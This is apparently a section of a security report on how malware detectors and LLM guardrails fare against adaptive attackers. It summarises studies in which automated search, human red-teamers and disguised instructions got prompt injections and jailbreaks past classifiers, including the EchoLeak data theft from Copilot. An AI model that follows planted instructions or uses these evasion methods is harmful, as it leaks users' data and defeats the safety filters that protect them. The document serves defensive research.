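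Joyce and colleagues also tested the classifier on 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from its training data. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the challenge files. The new-family test contained a smaller share of malware, which tends to lower this measure, so the real gap may be wider. The challenge files, which had already got past other detectors, were therefore difficult for reasons beyond being new. The dataset doesn't record whether their creators had deliberately disguised them.

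Even these figures may be too favourable. The dataset labels a file malicious only if at least five unrelated antivirus products eventually flagged it, and harmless if none did. Malware that every product still misses therefore counts as harmless.

### Training a detector to resist disguise

An obvious defence is adversarial training, in which developers create disguised files, label them as malicious and retrain the detector on them. PDFrate's designers had proposed a version of this, and Šrndić and Laskov tested it on their own copy of the detector. It worked well against the attack the designers had expected, but accuracy fell below 10% against Šrndić and Laskov's attack until they added examples of that attack to the training data.

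Broader adversarial training can make a detector flag many harmless files as malware. Chen and colleagues cite earlier attempts that raised the false positive rate to as much as 85% for PDFs and 67% for Android apps.

They tried to get a guarantee instead. A PDF has a tree structure, with up to 42 main branches in their data. They trained neural networks to keep classifying a malicious file as malicious after any insertion or deletion within a chosen number of branches. For each test file, they calculated bounds on the network's output across all the permitted changes. If every output within those bounds meant "malicious", the file had a certificate like those for text classifiers, but with a radius measured in branches.

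The table shows the share of malicious test files for which this guarantee held. The "monotonic" detector uses a different method, in which adding a feature can never make a file look less malicious.

| Detector | False positive rate | Deletions in one branch | Insertions in one branch | Insertions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 0% |
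| Verified for one branch | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Verified for insertions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 88.99% |
| Monotonic | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 99.04% |

The adversarially trained detector shows why the guarantee is useful. When Chen and colleagues attacked it with insertions in one branch, it still recognised 84.6% of the files, but they couldn't guarantee its classification of any of them, so a better attack might have defeated it completely.

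However, attackers aren't limited to the permitted changes. For every file, an improved version of Xu and colleagues' search eventually evaded the detector verified for one branch, though it had to change up to 3.6 times as many features as it did against the ordinary network. Placing malicious content inside a harmless PDF, which the guarantee doesn't cover, evaded this detector every time. An attack designed for the monotonic detector evaded it on every file by changing ten or fewer features.

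The detector verified for insertions anywhere did best. It still recognised 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack designed for it, and the attack had stopped making progress. It also recognised about half of the harmless PDFs with malicious content added. But its false positive rate was 27 times that of the ordinary network, or almost 19,000 false alarms per million harmless files.

These results show that training can make evasion much harder, and that a guarantee can cover a useful set of changes with tolerable tradeoffs. It would be difficult to extend such a guarantee to prompt injections because nobody can list every way to phrase a request, whereas Chen and colleagues could list the branches of a PDF.

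### Protection that doesn't depend on the verdict

Other defences work even when a detector is wrong, and the simplest is to fix the bug that the malware exploits. The 500 files in Xu and colleagues' experiment relied on two vulnerabilities in Adobe's reader, catalogued in 2007 and 2009. Opening one of these files in a reader without those bugs doesn't run the attacker's code, however a classifier scores the file. Like parameterised queries, the fix prevents one particular kind of harm, though attackers could still exploit a new bug.

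A sandbox limits what a program can reach if an attacker takes control of it. Xu and colleagues relied on one in their experiment, which opened up to 1,000 malicious PDFs an hour in virtual machines. In many cases the attacker's code ran and tried to download more malware, but the machines had no internet connection, and a simulated network answered the requests with useless files. This protection did not depend on a detector recognising the PDFs. Sandboxes can have bugs, however, and an attacker can do more inside a sandbox that allows access to the network or to private files.

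Code signing prevents unapproved programs from running. A publisher signs a program with a secret key, and the operating system checks the signature before running it. Changing the signed code invalidates the signature, so an attacker can't edit a signed program and still pass the check. However, a signature shows only who approved the code, and attackers have stolen keys and signed malware with them.

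The protection comes from enforcing the signature rule, so a computer that runs only programs from approved publishers will reject an unsigned one whatever its other features are. In Joyce and colleagues' classifier, signatures are only one group of features among many, so other features can outweigh a missing signature. The rule is less useful for documents, since people need to open PDFs from strangers, just as an agent needs to read emails from them.

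Permissions limit the damage that an accepted program can do. An Android app without permission to read text messages can't normally read them, even if a detector wrongly classifies it as harmless. Pierazzi and colleagues' disguised apps got past the detectors but would still have needed the same permissions as the original malware to do the same harm.

Restricting a program's access works best when its legitimate job doesn't require dangerous permissions. A torch app has no reason to read messages, so the user loses nothing by refusing it permission. A messaging app needs to read messages and use the network, which is the same access a thief needs to steal them. An agent that answers a user's email also needs this kind of access.

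## How do LLM guardrails fare when the attacker adapts?

Researchers test guardrails much as they test malware detectors, by revising an attack until it gets past the detector and still works. Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations ran the broadest of these tests. They released their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

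### Four ways to attack a defence

Nasr and colleagues consider attackers at all three access levels described earlier, from complete knowledge of the model's internals to seeing only its final output. At every level, the attacker has plenty of computing power. The researchers wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all, and they left the question of how much effort that would take for later work. This is normal in security research. Encryption counts as secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, and a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day offers no comparable protection. But the success rates describe a patient, well-equipped attacker, and would be much lower for someone who gives up after three tries.

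All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose some text, score how well it works, keep the best attempts and use them to propose more. There are four families:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate which words to swap, though they are still unreliable on text.
- In reinforcement learning attacks, a second language model writes the text, and the researchers train it on the scores its attempts receive.
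- Search-based attacks keep a pool of promising attempts and have a language model write variations on them, much as Xu and colleagues' program varied PDFs.
- In human red-teaming, people write the attacks, and more than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence robust if any one of these attacks breaks it, however well it does against the others. The condition for clearing taint also fails with a single counterexample. Surviving all four attacks doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because a fifth could still break it. The researchers say that testers can do no more than try hard to break a defence and fail.

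### Four guardrails under test

Four of the 12 defences are guardrails that screen what an agent reads. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google Cloud's Model Armor is proprietary.

Nasr and colleagues tested all four on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles things like email, calendars and chat, and some of what it reads contains an injection. They used 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. They first tried a fixed attack template that comes with AgentDojo, then the search-based attack, with up to 800 attempts per pairing. After each attempt, the search received the agent's output and the detector's verdict and confidence score.

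The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against agents running on two models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Guardrail | Fixed template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
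| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor at least 90% of the time. It beat PIGuard less often, 71% of the time, but PIGuard had stopped the fixed template every time and so would have looked perfect in a static test.

An attack on a guarded agent can fail because the guardrail catches it or because the agent ignores it, so the useful comparison is with the first row, which has no guardrail. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never worked even without a guardrail, so a guardrail that did nothing would have scored perfectly on that test. The search succeeded 75% of the time, with or without PromptGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the GPT-5 Mini figures too, but they did not test this.

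Protect AI's detector sometimes mistook the secret that the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it. The researchers left those tasks out of its results, so its 81% attack success rate doesn't mean that it made the agent easier to attack. They also warn against ranking all 12 defences by this rate, because they generally tested each one with its developer's own procedure and the benchmarks differ.

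The confidence scores helped the search. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.95 to 0.80 knows the last change was an improvement, even though the detector still blocked the text. A stranger emailing someone else's agent wouldn't normally see these scores, but anyone can download Protect AI's detector or PIGuard, run it and read the scores.

### Beating the detector and beating the agent

Protect AI's detector had already failed in an earlier study. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences, three of which were detectors. They gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence. Their 100 test cases came from InjecAgent, a collection of simulated injections. Half were meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as transferring money, and half to make it steal data.

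The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. Without any defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time against an agent running on the model Vicuna-7B, but only 9% of the time against one running on Llama 3 8B. The adapted attacks therefore succeeded more often against a defended Llama agent than the original attacks did against an undefended one. Adapting the attacks made them better at getting the agent to comply as well as at avoiding the detector, so the success rate reflects both improvements.

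Zhan and colleagues separated these effects by also counting how many attacks each detector caught. Protect AI's classifier caught 61% of the original attacks. After adaptation, it caught 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. Vicuna itself, when prompted to judge whether a text contained an injection, caught 34% of the original attacks and none of the adapted ones.

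The third detector was a perplexity filter, which flags text that is hard for a language model to predict. It caught none of the original injections, because they were written in normal sentences. It caught 65% of attacks containing the gibberish that a standard automated method produces, but only 1% once the attack software had to write text that read naturally. Testing with the standard method alone would have made the filter look fairly effective.

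Zhan and colleagues' attacker had more access than most real attackers would, and the two models were small even by 2025 standards. They also didn't measure how the defences affected harmless tasks. Their figures show how much a detector's performance can drop, but aren't directly comparable with AgentDojo's.

### People against automated search

In 29 cases, the competitors and the automated search attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. The competitors collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). These cases were a selected subset and included defences other than guardrails.

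Much of the gap between the competitors and the search comes from counting all the competitors as one attacker, while the search ran only once on each case. Three people tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. But a public system faces many attackers at once, so the collective figure is relevant to anyone running one.

The competitors managed this with less information than the search used. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know whether a defence was present, so they had no confidence scores.

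The share of submissions that succeeded in the competition is a poor measure of a defence, because it depends on what people chose to submit. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a guardrail and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Each challenge had a prize for the shortest successful text, so people who had found something that worked probably kept submitting shorter versions of it.

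Nasr and colleagues note that a simple program finds errors in image classifiers far more reliably than any person can, but with text, skilled people still found attacks that the automated search missed. A guardrail that survives an automated test may therefore still fail against people, and the researchers recommend testing with both automated attacks and human attackers.

### Why harmless-looking text gets through

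Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as something routine, such as a company rule or a step the agent had to finish before it could answer. They were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user's instructions. Such text is common in real workplaces, so a detector that sees it without its context can catch these injections only by also blocking many ordinary messages.

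Two of the four guardrails, Protect AI and PIGuard, were already blocking too much. With either in place, the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 detectors on harmless tool results and found that false alarms were the cause. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless results in AgentDojo, enough to interrupt 59.8% of tasks, and a version of Protect AI's detector did slightly worse. The larger PromptGuard 2 model flagged only 0.6%, which is consistent with PromptGuard's small effect on the agent's usefulness in the earlier study.

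PIGuard's relatively good result against the search (71%) probably owed a lot to how much it blocked. Liu found that, at its default threshold, PIGuard caught about three-quarters of the injections in one AgentDojo test but also flagged 20% of the harmless results. When Liu set the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

Yet on BIPIA, another collection of injections, PIGuard caught 95.1% at the same 1% false positive rate and ranked first of the 15. Its training data contained 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's test weren't among them, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of documents. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, though only as short prompts. Familiarity with their wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. When Liu placed all 62 inside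 tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had seen before and 55.8% of the others.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that a detector's verdict depends on features of text that the attacker writes and the agent retrieves. The attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change those features until the verdict changes. They argue that security depends on whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task, which the attacker can't rewrite.

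Researchers tested seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, against attackers who saw only how the agent behaved. On one small model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The real gap may be smaller, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers chose for being vulnerable.

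A detector can still miss many injections when it is given the user's request. Liu asked two general-purpose language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whether each tool result contained an attempt to make the agent do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections, fewer than the best specialised detectors caught without seeing the request. Liu tried only one wording of the question, and a larger model might make better use of the request.

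Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having as one part of a broader defence, because they are easy to add to a system and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

### Newer guardrails

Detectors improved during 2026, at least on fixed tests. The best detector in Liu's comparison, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a second set of agent tasks, at a 1% false positive rate. Its developers had trained it on text similar to what an agent reads, namely documents and tool results with planted instructions. But it caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA. Liu used no adaptive attacks and treats all the detection rates as upper limits.

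Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, ran both kinds of test on BrowseSafe-Guard, a new guardrail that uses a small classifier to check web pages before a browsing agent reads them. The researchers collected injections, most from real websites, and tried them on an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A program then revised each failed injection based on what the agent had done, up to a total of 64 attempts.

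| | No guardrail | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections that succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success after up to 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections and cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. This supports Nasr and colleagues' view that detectors help against attackers who don't adapt. Against the program that revised its attacks, BrowseSafe-Guard cut successful attacks by only a tenth. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 got past the detector. The other 14 succeeded even though it blocked the page, in some cases because blocking the page disrupted the user's task, which was all the attacker wanted.

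The attack program used the agent's behaviour as feedback and didn't need the detector's confidence scores, so hiding those scores is unlikely to protect a guardrail for long. Hiding them didn't protect the PDF detectors either.

Larger models raise false alarms too. Chen and colleagues also asked 16 models to judge whether a page contained an injection. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate overall of the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard flagged between 1.35% and 7.40%, depending on the page's format.

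One reason to keep a separate check is that a model can apparently recognise an attack and still follow it during a task. In the same experiment, in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, that model recognised the injection when the researchers showed it the page separately and asked only whether the page contained one.

At least one newer guardrail has held up against adaptive attacks so far. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for browsing agents that reads a page's code, a screenshot and the user's request. During training, an attacking model kept looking for text that the current version missed, and the researchers trained the next version on what it found. They then tested WARD with PIArena, an adaptive attack framework that other researchers had built for different kinds of tasks. The attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 92% against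 PromptGuard. WARD wrongly flagged only about 0.25% of the steps in ordinary browsing tasks.

This result is much better than that of any of the four guardrails Nasr and colleagues tested, and it shows that attacks need not succeed against every classifier as often as they did in that study. But WARD has faced a weaker challenge. In the test closest to its intended use, the attacker was a program that had helped to train WARD, and it had at most ten attempts per case, compared with 800 for Nasr and colleagues' search. The attacker succeeded in no more than 5.6% of cases. No outside experts have yet spent weeks trying to defeat WARD with money at stake.

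Two papers on jailbreak detectors also report good results from their developers' adaptive tests. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a search aimed at its detector never succeeded. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports finding no reliable way to manipulate its detector, though some of the attacks reused known injection patterns. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had equally good results from their own developers.

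### What real attackers do

All these success rates come from researchers who set out to break a defence. Evidence about attackers with ordinary motives is much scarcer. This report's largest source on them is Chen and colleagues' collection of 32,187 web pages based on injections that a commercial browsing agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026.

Most of these attackers seem unskilled. About 96% of the injections in the full collection did not disguise their instructions. In a sample of 1,024 tasks, drawn from the real injections and some older test cases, the original text succeeded between 0.49% and 4.00% of the time, depending on which of seven models the agent used. Revising the text with automated tools that already existed raised the success rate to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5 and to between 65% and 95% against the other six models.

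Attackers may not have needed to adapt, because someone who plants an instruction on a public page can wait for an agent that will follow it. Their methods do change, though. In the first nine months of 2026, Chen and colleagues found 133 new combinations of technique, position on the page and goal, in addition to the 481 they had recorded by the end of 2025.

The researchers included a page only if the agent's existing classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 suspicious patterns, and language models then had to agree that it contained an injection. An attack that looked like an ordinary company notice could have escaped all of these checks. The collection is therefore good evidence about crude attacks, but it doesn't reliably show how many attackers already evade guardrails.

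*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a deployed assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. The flaw let an outsider steal internal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting this kind of injection, then got around several other protections that limited how data could leave the system, including one that removed links.

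Researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it was fixed by June, according to Willison (2025). TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated it critical. The case shows that an attack can evade a production classifier outside a simulation, on a system holding real company data. Because security researchers found the flaw, we can't tell from this case how often criminals manage something similar.

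Willison had already seen variants of this attack on about a dozen products. In each product, an assistant could access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. The agent that answers a user's overnight email can do all three.

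## Can better training, rewriting or layering close the gap?

Most of those guardrails had to recognise any instruction that an outsider might plant in any document. Classifiers have done much better at a narrower job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The strongest public evidence for guardrails is that when Anthropic paid people to break these classifiers, each serious success typically took tens of hours.

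### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain English. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while forbidden content includes how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

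A language model that Anthropic has trained to answer any request then writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless text collected from contractors so the classifiers learn what to allow. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new training data. The spam filters in Lowd and Meek's experiments could recover from an attack only after their operators had examples of it.

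The first version used two classifiers. One read the whole prompt before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each token, estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the answer stopped there.

The researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code that makes the answer understandable only to someone who has seen the question. Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility proof depends on the filter not having the code, so this training closes part of the gap they identified.

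### Thousands of hours of attempts

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon, so one leaked answer would help much less.

The participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours, and the researchers' central estimate was 4,720. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody roughly matched an unguarded model's detail on more than six. One apparent success was due to a programming error that kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier triggered.

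The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on Claude's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. With this version, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. But this was an automated test on a fixed set of attempts, and the human testing was done on a different system from the one with acceptable increases in refusals and compute. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

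### Reading the question with the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in substitute words, which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer.

Such disguises make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. Because the drop varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that lower performance less.

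Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it and passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the lighter classifier is a linear probe, which needs almost no extra computing because it just takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as the model writes.

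The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
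| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal one. The system refused one exchange in 2,000, a far lower false positive rate than that of most of the injection detectors in the previous section.

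Costs clearly fell, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final system were as easy to break as the one in the first row, 198,000 independent attempts would produce three or four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties also offered different rewards and used partly different questions.

Bounty hunters aren't the most capable attackers either. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

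In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing the method with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports results for Anvil, which is built on Claude and is apparently the same system. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In 23 of 24 biology comparisons, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had, and it matched them in the other. It also got past the cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, taking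 between half an hour and three and a half hours.

Anthropic can use these findings to fix its classifiers before anyone else discovers the same weaknesses. But the findings also mean that hours of human effort are no longer a good guide to how long a well-equipped attacker would need.

A classifier can also fail because nobody has switched it on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were inactive for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Sanitizers have an advantage here because taint analysis reports any path to a sink that bypasses them.

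### Why weapons are easier to filter than injections

We shouldn't expect the same results from a guardrail against prompt injection, because whether an instruction in an email is an attack depends on who sent it and what the user wanted. By contrast, a classifier can judge instructions for purifying a nerve agent largely by their content, since they are dangerous whoever asks for them.

People also rarely ask Claude about forbidden topics such as restricted chemicals, so the classifier can block a wide range of related exchanges along with the dangerous ones and still refuse only one exchange in 2,000. Injections, however, consist of instructions, which are also common in ordinary documents, such as requests to reply to an email, pay an invoice or click a link. A guardrail that blocked everything resembling an instruction would stop the agent from working.

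A weapons classifier can also catch an attack by checking the model's answer. However a user phrases the question, the answer has to contain usable technical detail, and disguising that detail makes the model worse at producing it. With an injection, the harmful output may be a short, normal command to send a file to an address. This task is so simple that the model can still complete it even when a disguise makes it much less capable.

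The two kinds of test also define failure differently. The system in the last row of the table did well because nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions, although one method worked on more than five. A guardrail with the same record would have failed against an attacker who wants one user's bank statements, because that attacker needs only a single email to work once.

Some guardrails need context that a weapons classifier can mostly do without. WARD receives the user's request, which supplies some of that context but can't show whether a statement in an email is true.

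### Rewriting the document

All the guardrails discussed so far accept or reject a text without changing it. Some newer filters rewrite the text, which makes them look more like *htmlentities*. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version called a firewall. Each of its two parts is an ordinary language model with written instructions and no special training.

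The first part, the Sanitizer, receives each tool result along with the user's task and the tool call that produced it. It writes a new version without anything that looks like a planted instruction, and the agent reads only this version. The second part, the Minimizer, acts before the agent calls a tool and removes from the call any private information the tool doesn't need.

The researchers tested both parts on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the attack template was fixed.

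| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Blocking detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 67.7% | 69.2% | 0.02% |
| Sanitizer and Minimizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

Rewriting has an advantage over blocking. If an email contains a meeting time and an injection, a blocking detector withholds both, while the Sanitizer can remove the injection and pass on the time. Under attack, the agent with the Sanitizer completed more than three times as many tasks as the agent with the detector. The drawback is that when there is no attack, the Sanitizer sometimes removes things the agent needs.

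The results on three other benchmarks were similar. On τ-bench, which tests agents in realistic conversations with users, the Sanitizer reduced successful attacks from 56% to zero, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks. On InjecAgent, the success rate of the basic attacks fell from 8.3% to 0.3%. On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from roughly 70% to 16.33%, the lowest of the defences tested. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining successes to the scoring, which counts some harmless tool calls as successful attacks.

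### What the zeros are worth

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that these benchmarks are too easy and partly broken. Agent Security Bench, for example, adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose it, then counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded only 9.25% of the time. With the Sanitizer on the original version, they succeeded 16.33% of the time, so changing the benchmark's rules reduced attack success more than adding the defence did.

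The same benchmark gives an agent full marks for calling the right tools in any order. One model got a perfect score by calling every tool available at every step.

InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent still completes the user's task, so a filter that deleted every document would appear to be a perfect defense. Its "enhanced" attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for its basic ones, probably because they looked more obviously malicious. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the user's task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails whether or not it obeys the attacker. Correcting such faults raised the share of tasks that an agent completed under one attack from 61% to 72%.

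The larger problem is that the attacks are fixed templates written without the Sanitizer in mind. PIGuard also had a perfect score against a fixed template until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried many phrasings and encodings against their own Sanitizer, and got a standard injection through by writing it in an unusual encoding. They demonstrated this for one pair of tasks, so we know that the Sanitizer can fail but not how often it would fail against a determined attacker.

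They conclude that the firewall is a good baseline, that benchmarks need adaptive attacks, and that reviewers should stop requiring results on InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench.

### Does rewriting give a guarantee?

The Sanitizer is a sanitizer in form, because it transforms the data. But clearing the taint would also require a proof that covers every input. For an HTML encoder, part of that proof is short: no rule ever writes a bare "<", so no input can produce one.

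Rewriting input with a language model moves the detection problem into the rewriting step without solving it. The model can output any text, including an exact copy of its input, and it removes an injection only if it recognises it. Otherwise, it passes the attacker's words to the agent, much as a validator would.

Rewriting also adds a new target, because the attacker can try to influence the output of the model that rewrites the text. An HTML encoder doesn't have this weakness because it applies the same rule to "<" regardless of the surrounding text. BEK can analyse rules that simple, but it can't analyse a language model.

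Escaping also loses no information, since a database that receives *O''Brian* stores O'Brian, whereas a rewriting model has to choose what to drop, and a faithful one will keep some dangerous material. In the refund email, for example, the agent needs the statement about the head of department's approval to make its decision, so removing it would make the email useless, but keeping it leaves the agent as exposed as before.

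Rewriting still helps, because an attack has to survive it and still persuade the agent, which is harder than doing either alone. An attack that depends on an exact sequence of odd characters, for example, is unlikely to survive a paraphrase. This should lower the attack success rate, but it doesn't justify endorsing the output. Ordinary code can provide a guarantee by restricting the output to something like a date or a number, because that restriction holds whatever the model writes.

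### The arithmetic of layers

If no single filter is good enough, a developer can use several. Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a second slice covers some of the holes in the first. How much a second filter helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first.

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks, and the system blocks a document if either one flags it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to 5% of 5% of attacks, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 5%. For two filters with the same miss rate *p*, and a correlation *r* between their errors, the formula is:

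```
joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)
```

With *p* at 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to about 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 1.7%. Some correlation is likely, because developers train guardrails on many of the same public attacks and the guardrails learn to flag the same phrases.

Independent errors have a drawback too, because they produce more false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, the pair blocks 1% of them when the filters' mistakes coincide and 1.99% when the mistakes are independent.

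The arrangement of the filters matters as much as the correlation. Some systems block a document only if both filters flag it, which reverses the effect.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, identical errors | Harmless documents blocked, independent errors | Harmless documents blocked, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | 0.25% | 5% | 1.99% | 1% |
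| Block only if both flag | 9.75% | 5% | 0.01% | 1% |

Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage systems are closer to the second row. The second classifier, which costs more to run, checks only what the first one flags, so an attacker who gets past the first avoids both. The researchers compensate by making the first stage very sensitive. The probe in their final system sends about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, roughly 100 times the share that the system finally refuses. This design saves a great deal of money, but the two stages don't act as independent barriers.

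The 0.25% and 5% figures are averages over some collection of attacks, like the miss rate of a single filter, so neither limits an attacker who chooses the input. At a joint miss rate of 0.25%, 2,500 out of a million differently worded injections would pass both filters. An attacker with copies of the filters can search for one of these directly, using the two scores together as a guide.

The attacker's search does become harder if the two filters look for different things, since a change that gets past one may trigger the other. With the PDF detectors, the benefit would have depended heavily on which one was added. Adding PDFrate to Hidost would have stopped few of the files that Xu and colleagues disguised against Hidost, while adding Hidost to PDFrate would have stopped nearly all of those disguised against PDFrate, at least until the attacker started testing against both.

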